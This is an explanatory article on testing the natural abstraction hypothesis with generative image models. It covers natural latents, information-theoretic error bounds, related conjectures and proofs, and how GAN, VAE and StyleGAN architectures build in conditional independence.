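# Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis in generative image models

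## The hypothesis, and the ideas needed to follow a test of it

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that only a small amount of information about any part of the world matters far away from it, and that different minds therefore come to use the same high-level concepts. Suppose a viewer sees only one patch of a photograph of a red bicycle, on the painted frame below the saddle. The viewer can predict the colour of a second patch of the frame near the front fork, but almost nothing else about it, because the exact pixel values depend on scratches, dust and noise in the camera's sensor, which differ from patch to patch. If the hypothesis holds for pictures in general, a short list of facts about an image (the colours, the light, the kind of object) should account for nearly everything that its distant patches share.

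John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), turned the idea into a research project in April 2021 with a post on the forum LessWrong, *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021). He proposed building a tool to measure the abstractions in any environment and check whether they were concepts that people recognise. Wentworth's reasoning was that people care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever about arrangements of atoms, so anyone who wants a machine to act on human wishes has to locate those objects in the machine's description of the world. That would be far easier if humans and machines converged on the same concepts.

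Wentworth set aside at least six months for the project, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, and published follow-up posts in April, August and September of the same year. He later worked with David Lorell, and their *Natural Latents* (2025) gives the mathematical conditions that a test in images relies on. Wentworth's yearly review of the programme, *The Plan* (2025), treats those conditions as a first step and leaves many questions open, including how a neural network represents such concepts internally.

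### The separate claims

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system contains all the information about it that is relevant far away. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He regards convergence as more mathematical, to be addressed with theorems, though experiments would have to show which theorems are worth proving.

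The world might allow good summaries even if two minds keep different pieces of them. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review and critique of Wentworth's programme, therefore states convergence more carefully: most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions, and the set of abstractions in use is roughly discrete. The paper illustrates discreteness with a rotating gear. One system might track the gear's speed, another its temperature, and a third only some weighted sum of the two. If every weighting worked equally well, there would be a continuous range of possible concepts and little reason for two minds to learn the same one.

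They also separate the claim that minds converge on natural abstractions from the claim that Wentworth's mathematics describes those abstractions. The second claim, which they call the redundant information hypothesis, is that natural abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system carry at once, or that the system conserves. Minds could well converge even if this description were wrong.

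An experiment on the images of a single generator (a neural network that produces images) bears most directly on abstractability and on the mathematical description, because it can test whether a few quantities account for what distant regions of an image share. It also gives some evidence about human-compatibility, since a researcher can check whether those quantities correspond to colour, lighting or species. It cannot test convergence. *The Plan* sketches the larger study needed for that, which would train a network on images or video, work out what it represents, repeat the process with other architectures and other data, and look for what recurs. Even this study would compare image networks only with each other, and they would all have learned from pictures that people chose to take.

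Chan, Lang and Jenner report that the evidence on convergence between networks is mixed. Different convolutional networks, which are a standard design for image recognition, often contain similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But Li and colleagues found features that appeared in one network and not in others, and Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks trained on a problem from abstract algebra learned different representations even with the same architecture and order of training data.

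In a reply to *The Plan*, a reader objects to human-compatibility on the grounds that concepts such as love and humour depend on the mind that has them, and may come naturally to humans but not to an AI. Photographs of bicycles and trees hardly address this objection, because they show examples of the physical, visible concepts for which the hypothesis is most plausible. Success with images would therefore be weak support for the claim about human concepts as a whole.

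### Information at a distance

Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a closed box. The molecules behave like small balls that bounce off each other and the walls, and an observer has measured every position and velocity with great but finite precision. When two balls collide, a slight error about the path of the first becomes a larger error about the path of the second, and the next collision multiplies the error again. Soon each ball's position depends on digits of the starting positions far beyond those the observer measured, so the measurements are useless for predicting where any particular ball is.

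Collisions do not change the total energy, the number of particles or the volume of the box, so an initial error in measuring these three quantities does not grow. The observer's best prediction is then the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the standard statistical description of molecules in a gas, for the given energy, particle number and volume. *The Plan* stresses that this holds whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence, since none of them can measure a real gas with perfect precision. This step extends the hypothesis from physics to minds, because the gas determines which summary is worth keeping for any observer.

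Very little ignorance is enough to produce the effect. *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* illustrates this with a rule, chosen at random from all possible ones, that turns a million input bits into one output bit. Someone who knows the rule and all but 50 of the input bits can hardly do better than guess the output, because the 50 unknown bits leave about 10¹⁵ possible inputs, and a random rule sends almost exactly half of these to 0 and half to 1. Nearly all rules with many inputs behave like this. Quantities such as energy, which can be predicted without knowing the details, are the exceptions.

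An image test needs distance in space rather than time, and Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with the same gas. At equilibrium, any sizeable chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and all such chunks give nearly the same estimate. Given the temperature, the detailed states of two chunks that are not too close together are approximately independent. The temperature corresponds to the bicycle's colour, and the motion of individual molecules corresponds to the grain.

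The analogy with a gas is limited because a photograph has no collisions to scramble its pixels. The argument for pictures has to rest on causes instead. In a photograph of a bicycle, one coat of paint and one sun affect the whole frame, while each scratch or flicker of the sensor affects a single spot. This argument is convincing for colour and grain, but less so for an edge that runs the length of the frame or for two wheels whose sizes have to match. We can't infer from the physics of gases how much of this intermediate structure a short list of facts would cover.

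### Entropy, mutual information and independence

Saying that patches "share" information, or are "independent" given the colour, requires definitions from probability and information theory. Examples with two outcomes are enough to show how these definitions work.

Entropy measures the average uncertainty about a random variable X, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. If half the bicycles in a collection are red and half are blue, the colour of a randomly chosen one has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If 90% are red, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because guessing "red" is usually right. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y.

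Two variables are independent when the probability of every combination is the product of the separate probabilities:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y)

Two separate fair coins satisfy this, since each of the four combinations has probability ½ × ½ = ¼. If the coins are glued together so that they always show the same face, the probability of two heads rises to ½ while the product of the separate probabilities is still ¼, so the condition fails.

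Mutual information measures how far two variables are from independence, as the amount by which knowledge of one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent. The separate coins have 0 bits and the glued coins have 1 bit. Intermediate values are more typical. Suppose half the bicycles are red and half blue, and a noisy camera shows the right colour in each of two patches 90% of the time, with independent errors. The patches then agree in 82% of pictures, and their mutual information is 0.32 bits.

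Conditional independence is the same condition within each value of a third variable Z:

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z)

The matching measure is the conditional mutual information, which is the mutual information that remains between X and Y once one knows Z:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y, Z)

If the conditional mutual information is zero, the two variables are conditionally independent given Z. In the noisy camera example, if Z is the bicycle's true colour, the 0.32 bits drop to 0, because the true colour is the only reason the patches agree. Among red bicycles alone, an error in one patch doesn't help predict an error in the other.

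Conditioning on a third variable can also create dependence. Suppose someone flips two fair coins in secret and announces only whether they match. The coins are independent before the announcement, but afterwards seeing one reveals the other, so their conditional mutual information is one bit. Conditioning on a poorly chosen variable may therefore make distant patches more dependent.

### Mediation and redundancy

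A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that is not observed directly. In the noisy camera example, the bicycle's true colour is a latent. In an image test, the observations are regions, each a patch of pixels treated as a single random variable. Wentworth and Lorell require a latent, written Λ, to meet two conditions.

Mediation holds when the regions are independent of each other given the latent Λ, so that Λ accounts for everything they share. Redundancy holds when each region X alone determines Λ exactly or nearly, meaning that H(Λ|X) is zero or small. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent, and the usual example is the temperature of a gas.

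A toy picture with a left and a right patch shows why both conditions are necessary. The bicycle is red or blue and the light is bright or dim, each with even odds. Each patch shows both the colour and the light perfectly, and also has one bit of grain of its own. The two patches therefore share 2 bits, and the candidates for Λ compare as follows.

| Candidate latent | Bits the patches still share | Uncertainty about the latent, from the left patch | Uncertainty about the latent, from the right patch |
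|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour and light | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour, light and the left patch's grain | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Colour alone is redundant but doesn't mediate, because the patches still have the light in common. Only colour and light together satisfy both conditions. If the left patch's grain is added to them, the latent still mediates but is no longer redundant, because the right patch doesn't reveal that grain. Mediation can always be achieved by adding more to the latent, up to an entire patch, so the redundancy condition is needed to keep the latent small. The theorems on natural latents show what follows for other minds when both conditions hold.

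Real images will satisfy the conditions only approximately. With the noisy camera, the true colour mediates perfectly, but a single patch leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about it. If larger patches gave the right colour 99% of the time, 0.08 bits would remain. The test result therefore depends on the size of the regions, and colour is an easy case. A few brown pixels could belong to a dog, a bear or a sofa, so "this is a dog" is redundant only over regions large enough to be recognisable. Even the bicycle's colour can't be recovered from a patch that falls on a tyre.

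### Why use a generator

A generator is a neural network that has learned to produce images resembling its training images. It has two advantages over a collection of photographs for this kind of test. It can produce as many samples as the available computing power allows, which matters because estimating mutual information takes a lot of data. Researchers can also read and set its internal variables, whereas they can't change one feature of a photographed scene, such as the light, and take the picture again. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes a tool that lets users create and edit images by directly changing a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. This is the company's own account of its product. It supports the claim that internal variables can steer an image, but not the separate claim that they can make distant regions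 independent.

The generator replaces the simulated environment in Wentworth's original plan. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposed simulating something realistic in reasonable detail, then checking whether the information relevant at a distance was low-dimensional. Calculating this by brute force requires integrating over all the noise variables in the simulation, which is infeasible for anything of realistic size. Drawing samples from a generator is easy by comparison, although estimating dependence from those samples has its own problems.

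Most current generators first compress images into a representation and then generate within it, as *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) explains. Engineers call that representation "latents". The term comes from the latent variables of statistics, but these latents don't have to satisfy mediation or redundancy. They may hold much local detail that no distant region shares.

Using a generator is convenient, but the test's findings apply only to the generator's images. A generator that reproduces texture well but overall composition badly would make distant regions look more independent than they are in photographs. Some designs also make regions independent given certain internal variables, even before training. A test that detected this independence would be detecting a feature of the generator's design, which is no evidence about the world.

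## What the theory predicts about distant parts of an image

No real image will satisfy the mediation and redundancy conditions exactly, so a test has to measure how far a candidate latent falls short of each. Wentworth and Lorell measure both shortfalls in bits and prove two theorems that still give useful guarantees when the shortfalls are small.

### The two errors

The mediation error compares the actual joint distribution of the latent and the regions with the distribution that would hold if the regions were independent given the latent. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average number of bits of evidence that samples from a distribution P provide against a rival distribution Q:

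D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical. For two regions X₁ and X₂ and a latent Λ, the mediation error is

D( P(Λ, X₁, X₂) ‖ P(Λ) P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ) ) = I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The factor P(Λ) cancels inside the logarithm, leaving the conditional mutual information from the previous section. With three or more regions, the divergence also measures dependence that exists only among several regions at once, which pairwise comparisons would miss.

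The redundancy error of a region is H(Λ|Xᵢ), and it has to be small for every region.

Both errors depend on how a researcher divides the image. Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a die with an unknown bias that is rolled 1,000 times. A single roll reveals very little about the bias, so treating each roll as a separate observation fails the redundancy condition badly. If the first 500 rolls are one observation and the last 500 another, each gives a good estimate of the bias. An image test should therefore use a few large regions rather than hundreds of small ones.

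### A mediator determines every redundant latent

By Theorem 1, if a latent Λ makes the regions independent, and each region alone determines another latent Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′. For example, if each patch of the bicycle frame alone reveals the frame's colour, the patches share that information, so any latent that makes them independent must determine the colour.

For two regions, the approximate version is

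H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ. The right side is the mediation error of Λ plus the two redundancy errors of Λ′. The proof takes a few lines. The uncertainty on the left consists of a part that seeing X₁ would remove and a part that would remain:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁, Λ)

The second term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), because extra knowledge never raises the average uncertainty. For the first term, the chain rule for mutual information gives

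I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′, X₂; X₁ | Λ) = I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | X₂, Λ)

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X₂), since X₁ can't remove more uncertainty about Λ′ than remains once X₂ is known. Adding the pieces gives the bound.

Wentworth and Lorell use diagrams instead of algebra. A lemma in their appendix shows that attaching a copy of a variable Y to a variable X in a diagram raises the diagram's error by at most H(Y|X). Attaching one copy of Λ′ to each region in the mediation diagram therefore produces the same three terms. They write the total as ε_med + 2ε_red, using one value for both redundancy errors, so the algebraic version is tighter when one region reveals more about Λ′ than the other.

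In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. Let Λ′ be the majority result of the first batch. The first batch determines Λ′ exactly, while the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty, almost all of it from cases where the bias is close to one half. The paper's formula guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate lowers this bound to 0.058 bits.

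### A colour seen through noisy pixels

Suppose a bicycle is red or blue with equal probability, and each pixel shows the wrong colour with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The true colour is an exact mediator, so the bound in Theorem 1 reduces to its two redundancy errors. With one pixel per region, the two pixels agree 90.5% of the time and share 0.547 bits of information. One pixel leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the colour. Any other exact mediator must therefore leave at most 0.573 bits of uncertainty about the colour, which is a weak guarantee for a variable with only 1 bit of entropy.

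The guarantee improves quickly with more pixels per region. All quantities in the table are in bits, and a latent's total error is its mediation error plus its two redundancy errors.

| Pixels per region | Information the regions share | Uncertainty about the colour from one region | Total error if the latent is the true colour | Total error if the latent is a copy of the left region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
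| 1 | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.573 | 0.453 |
| 3 | 0.918 | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.899 |
| 9 | 0.9996 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 2.58 |

With nine pixels the bound is 0.0004 bits. It rises to 0.001 bits if a researcher keeps only the majority vote of each region, because this discards the margin, and a 9–0 vote is stronger evidence than a 5–4 vote.

A copy of a whole region always mediates, so a small mediation error is weak evidence that a latent is meaningful. The copy's only error, shown in the last column, is the uncertainty about it that remains when the right region is known. This error grows as the regions gain pixels with independent noise.

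With one pixel per region, however, the copy has a lower total error than the true colour. The preference for colour appears only when the regions are large enough to reveal the colour.

A constant is also always available as a latent. It has no redundancy error, and its mediation error equals the shared information. Alfred and Jeremy, who worked on a conjecture about natural latents discussed below, show that for any two variables, either a constant or a copy keeps every error at or below the smallest of I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). A candidate from an image generator should do clearly better than this baseline. A much better latent may exist, as it does for nine pixels, where the baseline is almost 1 bit.

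### Translation between two observers

Theorem 2 applies the same reasoning to two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same images. It assumes that they divide each image into the same regions, assign the same probability to every combination of contents for those regions, and each use a latent that makes the regions independent. Bob may otherwise choose any latent. Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers if and only if hers is a natural latent.

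The "if" part follows from Theorem 1, because Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. For the "only if" part, Bob can choose either region X₁ or region X₂ as his latent. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so each region alone must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition. When the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee is only that Bob's latent leaves little uncertainty about Alice's.

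A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains its information. It is also the largest redundant latent, because it contains the information in every other one. Two natural latents over the same regions must carry the same information, although their labels for it may differ. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this makes natural latents useful to many kinds of mind, because a system with limited memory would benefit from the smallest sufficient summary, and a system with unreliable inputs would benefit from information that it can recover from any of them.

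If a researcher found a natural latent in one image generator, the theorem would imply that other models must contain the same information, provided they make the same predictions about the same regions and their own latents explain the dependence between those regions. The information might still be hard to extract, because "determines" allows the function from one latent to the other to be arbitrarily complicated. For example, a model could store the bicycle's colour in a form that nobody knows how to decode.

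### The earlier versions of the theory

Wentworth arrived at these conditions through two earlier ideas about information that survives many steps. The first appears in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on be the later versions, each depending only on the one before. No step can add information about M₀, so the mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) never rises as n grows. Since it also can't fall below zero, it approaches a limit, and near that limit each step preserves almost all the remaining information. Over a long distance, information is therefore either preserved almost perfectly at nearly every step or lost.

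A step preserves all the information only if some function of one message always equals some function of the next. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. If every player passes on the right number of words but garbles the words, only the length of the message survives. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, a note by Leon Lang, states the underlying condition for variables with finitely many values: M₁ and M₂ carry the same amount of information about M₀ exactly when any value of M₁ and any value of M₂ that can occur together give the same prediction about M₀.

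In an image, M₀ could be a small patch and the later messages could be larger and larger square frames of pixels around it. The theorem would then apply if each frame screened off everything inside it from everything outside. A photograph may not meet this condition, because sunlight reaches the patch and the outer frames without passing through the pixels in between.

The constraints also need to be exact only in the limit. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, with a small random error in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two more pieces to match each of those, and so on. No individual piece preserves the original length exactly, but because the errors of more and more pieces cancel out, the average length changes less at each round and carries information about the original string indefinitely. The average colour of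 larger and larger frames could behave in the same way.

In a review below the post, a reader calls the mathematics close to tautological, since the theorem shows little more than that uncertainty about M₀ eventually stops growing. The reader also points out that the variable to predict stays fixed in the theorem, and only the location of the information source changes. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether one short summary of a patch could be used to predict many different distant patches, as the natural abstraction hypothesis requires.

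*Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) removes the dependence on a particular sequence of frames. It repeatedly picks one variable at random from a set and redraws its value given all the others. Whatever information survives many repetitions counts as redundant. With a coin and a perfect written record of its result, the process never loses the result, because each determines the other. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, the process has roughly a 20% chance of losing the original result each time it has redrawn both, and almost no trace of that result remains after 100 steps.

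Similarly, in the colour example with one pixel per region, the correlation with the original pixel falls to 0.12 after ten redraws. With nine pixels per region, the majority colour changes on average once in about 15,000 redraws, while the pattern of individual errors disappears almost immediately.

Wentworth argues that once the surviving quantities are fixed, variables that are far apart become independent, whichever sequence of frames defines "far". He aimed for a physicist's standard of rigour and said he expected subtle errors in the proofs. In a finite system where every combination of values is possible, resampling eventually erases all information about the starting values. The argument therefore needs infinitely many variables, and its result depends on whether the number of variables or the number of steps goes to infinity first. In practice, a researcher could look for quantities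 that survive much longer than the rest. The method redraws a region using all the others together, whereas the later redundancy condition requires each region to reveal the latent by itself.

### Noise inside the latent

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a weaker, "stochastic" form of redundancy, which requires I(X₂; Λ | X₁) to be small, so that someone who has seen one region learns little more about the latent from the other, and likewise with the regions swapped. The newer "deterministic" form requires H(Λ|Xᵢ) to be small. The two forms differ when a latent contains noise that appears in neither region. Adding 100 unrelated coin flips to a latent that consists of the bicycle's colour doesn't change the stochastic errors, but it raises each deterministic error by 100 bits. A generator's internal variables may well contain noise like this.

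Translation still works in the stochastic form, but *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* explains that one agent's latent is then a function of the other's plus some independent noise. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know whether they could always remove the noise. They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with small errors, a deterministic one exists with comparably small errors, and in April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

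In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred and Jeremy worked through it for about 20 hours and found a fatal flaw. One step was supposed to raise the error by a small multiple, but it could raise it without limit. Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the claim and said the problem was still open.

Alfred and Jeremy then searched numerically for counterexamples to the conjecture itself. For pairs of binary variables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. The ratio was highest when the two variables agreed 89% of the time, a case close to the single-pixel example. For variables with three values, the highest reliable ratio was about 1.79. Their optimiser often got stuck on larger problems, so this evidence covers only very small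 systems.

*Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave a new proof of the conjecture on 11 August 2026. A commenter there shows that a stronger claim is false. If the deterministic latent has to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, its redundancy errors can be larger by any factor, because only a stochastic latent can use a coin toss to switch between two summaries. Allowing a slightly larger mediation error avoids this counterexample. The proof is recent and the previous one was flawed, so there is reason to wait for independent checks.

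The result would let researchers search in two stages when testing images. They could first look for three variables that meet the stochastic conditions, which are relatively easy to check in data because they only require that, given any one of the variables, the other two are independent. After finding such a triple, they could look for the noise-free quantity that the two regions share.

### When no natural latent exists

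An exact natural latent exists between two regions only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the regions are independent given that common value. The noisy bicycle fails this test at any region size. Every combination of pixel values has some chance of occurring, so the only functions that always agree are constants.

*Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) relates natural latents to two older measures from information theory. Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that can be computed exactly from either of the two variables alone, so it corresponds to redundancy. Wyner common information is the information in the smallest variable that makes the two independent, so it corresponds to mediation. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal. For the bicycle with one pixel per region, the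 Gács–Körner common information is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.547 bits, and the Wyner common information is 0.880 bits. The *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* uses a relaxed version of the first measure that a neural network can estimate from samples.

Since exact natural latents are so fragile, the practical question is how small both errors can be at once. A follow-up post, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), derives an identity that holds for any latent and any two regions:

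I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The left side is the total stochastic redundancy error. The right side is the information in the latent beyond what the regions share, plus the mediation error. For the single-pixel bicycle, this gives 0.880 − 0.547 + 0 = 0.333 bits.

The post then derives the best trade-off between the two errors for two quantities that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, such as noisy readings of one room's brightness from two cameras. A latent that mediates exactly must have a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for one of the quantities. At a correlation of 0.8, the readings share 0.74 bits and the minimum redundancy error is 0.42 bits. Allowing 0.05 bits of mediation error lowers that minimum to 0.26 bits. No latent can bring both errors below about 0.16 bits at this correlation.

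The redundancy error of an exact mediator rises towards half a bit as the correlation approaches 1, and drops to zero only when the readings are identical. The biased die shows why larger regions don't reduce this error. However long the first batch of rolls is, a second batch of the same length halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias.

Larger regions can remove nearly all the uncertainty about a discrete latent, such as whether a bicycle is red or blue. For a continuous latent such as brightness, some error remains, but it becomes small compared with the shared information, which keeps growing with the size of the regions. Continuous latents also pose a problem for the deterministic form, because they have infinitely many digits and no noisy region can reveal them all. A researcher would have to round them, and values close to a rounding boundary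 would then cause errors, as they did for Carol's majority result.

### Small differences between models

Theorem 2 assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions. Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows what can happen when their predictions are only close. In its example, a channel takes a million random bits as input and outputs a million bits. The channel either copies its input or is broken, in which case the output is unrelated to the input. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, while Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

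The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small for a system of this size. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because the two ends have almost nothing in common in his model. Each latent meets the conditions for a natural latent in its owner's model with an error of about a billionth of a bit.

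Realistic differences between image models can easily exceed 50 bits. A 256 by 256 image has 65,536 pixels, so two generators whose predictions differ by 0.01 bits per pixel differ by about 655 bits over the whole image. Most such differences probably concern texture and do not affect the large-scale latents, but the theorem does not guarantee this, and a match between two generators would need separate evidence.

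Several commenters doubt that the result is a defect. A short scientific paper can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain and completely change how its readers describe the brain, so a few bits of evidence should sometimes change which concepts are appropriate. Alice and Bob do believe very different things about the channel, and the problem may be using KL divergence to measure similarity.

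Wentworth considers other measures, but is reluctant to give up KL divergence because of its connections to thermodynamics. A second remedy is to choose the latent more carefully. In July 2024 he added a proof that latents built by resampling change by a limited amount when the predictions change, although he called the bound mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows. A related result, from *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024), is that if a latent remains natural when the proportions of a mixture change, it is also natural in each component. A researcher could use this by changing the proportion of indoor and outdoor scenes and checking whether the same latent still works.

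His third proposal is to define natural latents over a single true distribution. A test inside one generator does this automatically, so the counterexample doesn't undermine its result. But the counterexample becomes a problem again when a researcher wants to extend the result to another generator or to real photographs.

### Concepts that no small part reveals

A few brown pixels aren't enough to identify a dog. A single atom is the extreme case, since it could equally belong to a cat or an elephant, but all the atoms together are enough to identify the animal. The information is synergistic, meaning that it exists in the combination and not in the parts. The two coins from the previous section are the smallest example, because you can't tell whether they match by looking at only one.

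Using larger parts solves the problem for a dog, but not for a precisely built machine whose overall state depends on how all its components are arranged and isn't revealed by any single one. Requiring only that all the parts but one together reveal the latent is too weak, because a viewer can still recognise a dog with many atoms missing.

An intermediate rule would require most random samples of, say, 2% of the parts to be sufficient. The simplest version of this rule fails because a message can be encoded so that it is recoverable from any 2% of the parts, while a single part gives no information about it. Such codes need parts with enormous entropy, so limiting the size of the parts might make the rule work, but this is still a conjecture.

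Another proposal builds concepts in levels, defining molecules over atoms and larger structures over molecules, but its definitions are still incomplete. Until one of these ideas works, an image test with fixed regions can detect only concepts that each region shows on its own. Failing to find "dog" among the natural latents of small patches would therefore be weak evidence against the broader hypothesis.

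## Which independence an image generator has by design

A generator computes each image from random inputs, so a researcher can often tell from its architecture alone whether a latent makes distant regions independent. For a candidate latent Λ, each region is a function of Λ and of whichever other random inputs reach it:

X₁ = G₁(Λ, N₁) and X₂ = G₂(Λ, N₂)

Here N₁ and N₂ are the sets of other random inputs that affect the first and second regions. If all these inputs are independent of Λ and of each other, and none belongs to both N₁ and N₂, then I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0. This is true for any values of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An untrained network that produces only coloured smears therefore satisfies mediation just as well as a trained one.

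### Codes that fix every pixel

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator receives both generated images and training images and estimates which are which. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them.

A plain GAN's only random input is its latent vector z. Since z determines every pixel, the mutual information between any two regions conditional on z is zero. The vector trivially mediates between the two regions, as a copy of either region would.

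Redundancy might also hold for an uninteresting reason. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, while z often has only 512 numbers. With exact pixel values, one patch could in principle be enough to work out z and hence the rest of the image, including the grain. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) explains that a traditional generator has to compute even irregular detail, such as the placement of individual hairs, from pseudorandom numbers that it derives from z. This uses up network capacity and sometimes leaves visible repeating patterns. Two distant tufts of hair may therefore look unrelated although both are computed from z. Rounding the pixels or adding a little noise would hide most of this link, so researchers have to state the precision at which a test reads the image.

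The same problem affects generators that decode images from a compressed representation, usually a grid of vectors, as *Generative modelling in latent space* explains. The VQGAN compressor's grid, for example, has one position for every 256 pixels. A good grid records that there is grass in a certain place but not the position of each blade, and the decoder fills in plausible blades. If the decoder has no random input of its own, the grid also determines those blades, so fixing the whole grid fixes the image.

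### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over codes, and a decoder, which turns a code into a distribution p(x|z) over images. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − D( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is high when the decoder predicts the image well from its code. The second is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed distribution p(z), and it limits how much information the code can hold. In the simplest design, the decoder predicts an average value for each pixel, and the model adds separate noise to each one:

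p(x|z) = Π p(xᵢ|z)

This product is the definition of conditional independence, so the code mediates by assumption. Suppose the code records a bicycle's colour but is too small to record the light. Distant patches of real photographs still brighten and darken together as the light changes, but the VAE's decoder gives them all an average brightness. The patches in its images are therefore still independent given the code, although the images are worse.

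The encoder makes it possible to run a real test on photographs. A researcher can encode each photograph, subtract the decoder's prediction from the original, and check whether the errors in distant regions are correlated. If two distant patches are brighter than predicted in the same photographs, the code has left out information about the lighting.

Practitioners often display the decoder's averages without the added noise, so the code determines every pixel, as in a GAN. Larger VAEs such as NVAE have several groups of latents, each depending on the groups before it, so the product formula applies only when all the groups are fixed. Whether fixing the first group alone makes two regions independent can depend on what the network has learned.

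### One style and millions of noise inputs

StyleGAN, introduced by Karras and colleagues, has separate inputs for the whole image and for each position. A mapping network turns z into a style vector w of 512 numbers. A synthesis network starts from a learned 4 by 4 grid, which is the same for every image, and enlarges it in steps to 1024 by 1024. It has 18 layers, two at each resolution. At every layer, w gives each feature the same strength at all positions. Each layer also receives its own grid of random numbers, one per position, for a total of about 2.8 million noise inputs.

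To find out what the noise does, Karras and colleagues generated 100 versions of a face with the same style but different noise, and measured how much each pixel varied. The variation was mainly in the hair, the outlines and parts of the background, while identity and pose stayed the same. They plausibly explain that the noise at each position is independent, so a network that used it to set the pose would produce inconsistent poses in different parts of the image, which the discriminator would detect.

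However, noise in the coarse layers, from 4 by 4 to 32 by 32, changed the large curls of the hair and the larger background features. Noise in the finer layers changed small curls and skin pores.

The architecture sets an upper limit on how far one noise input can spread. If the input affects a patch W positions wide at one resolution, doubling the resolution makes the patch 2W wide. In the standard design, two 3 by 3 convolutions and a short smoothing filter then add two positions each, making the patch 2W + 6 wide. The table applies this rule to the earlier layer at each resolution, where an input spreads furthest, and leaves out normalisation.

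| Resolution of the layer | Noise inputs per layer | Greatest width affected in the final image, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | Whole image |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | Up to the whole image |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 570 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 282 |
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 138 |
| 256 × 256 | 65,536 | 30 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 1,048,576 | 3 |

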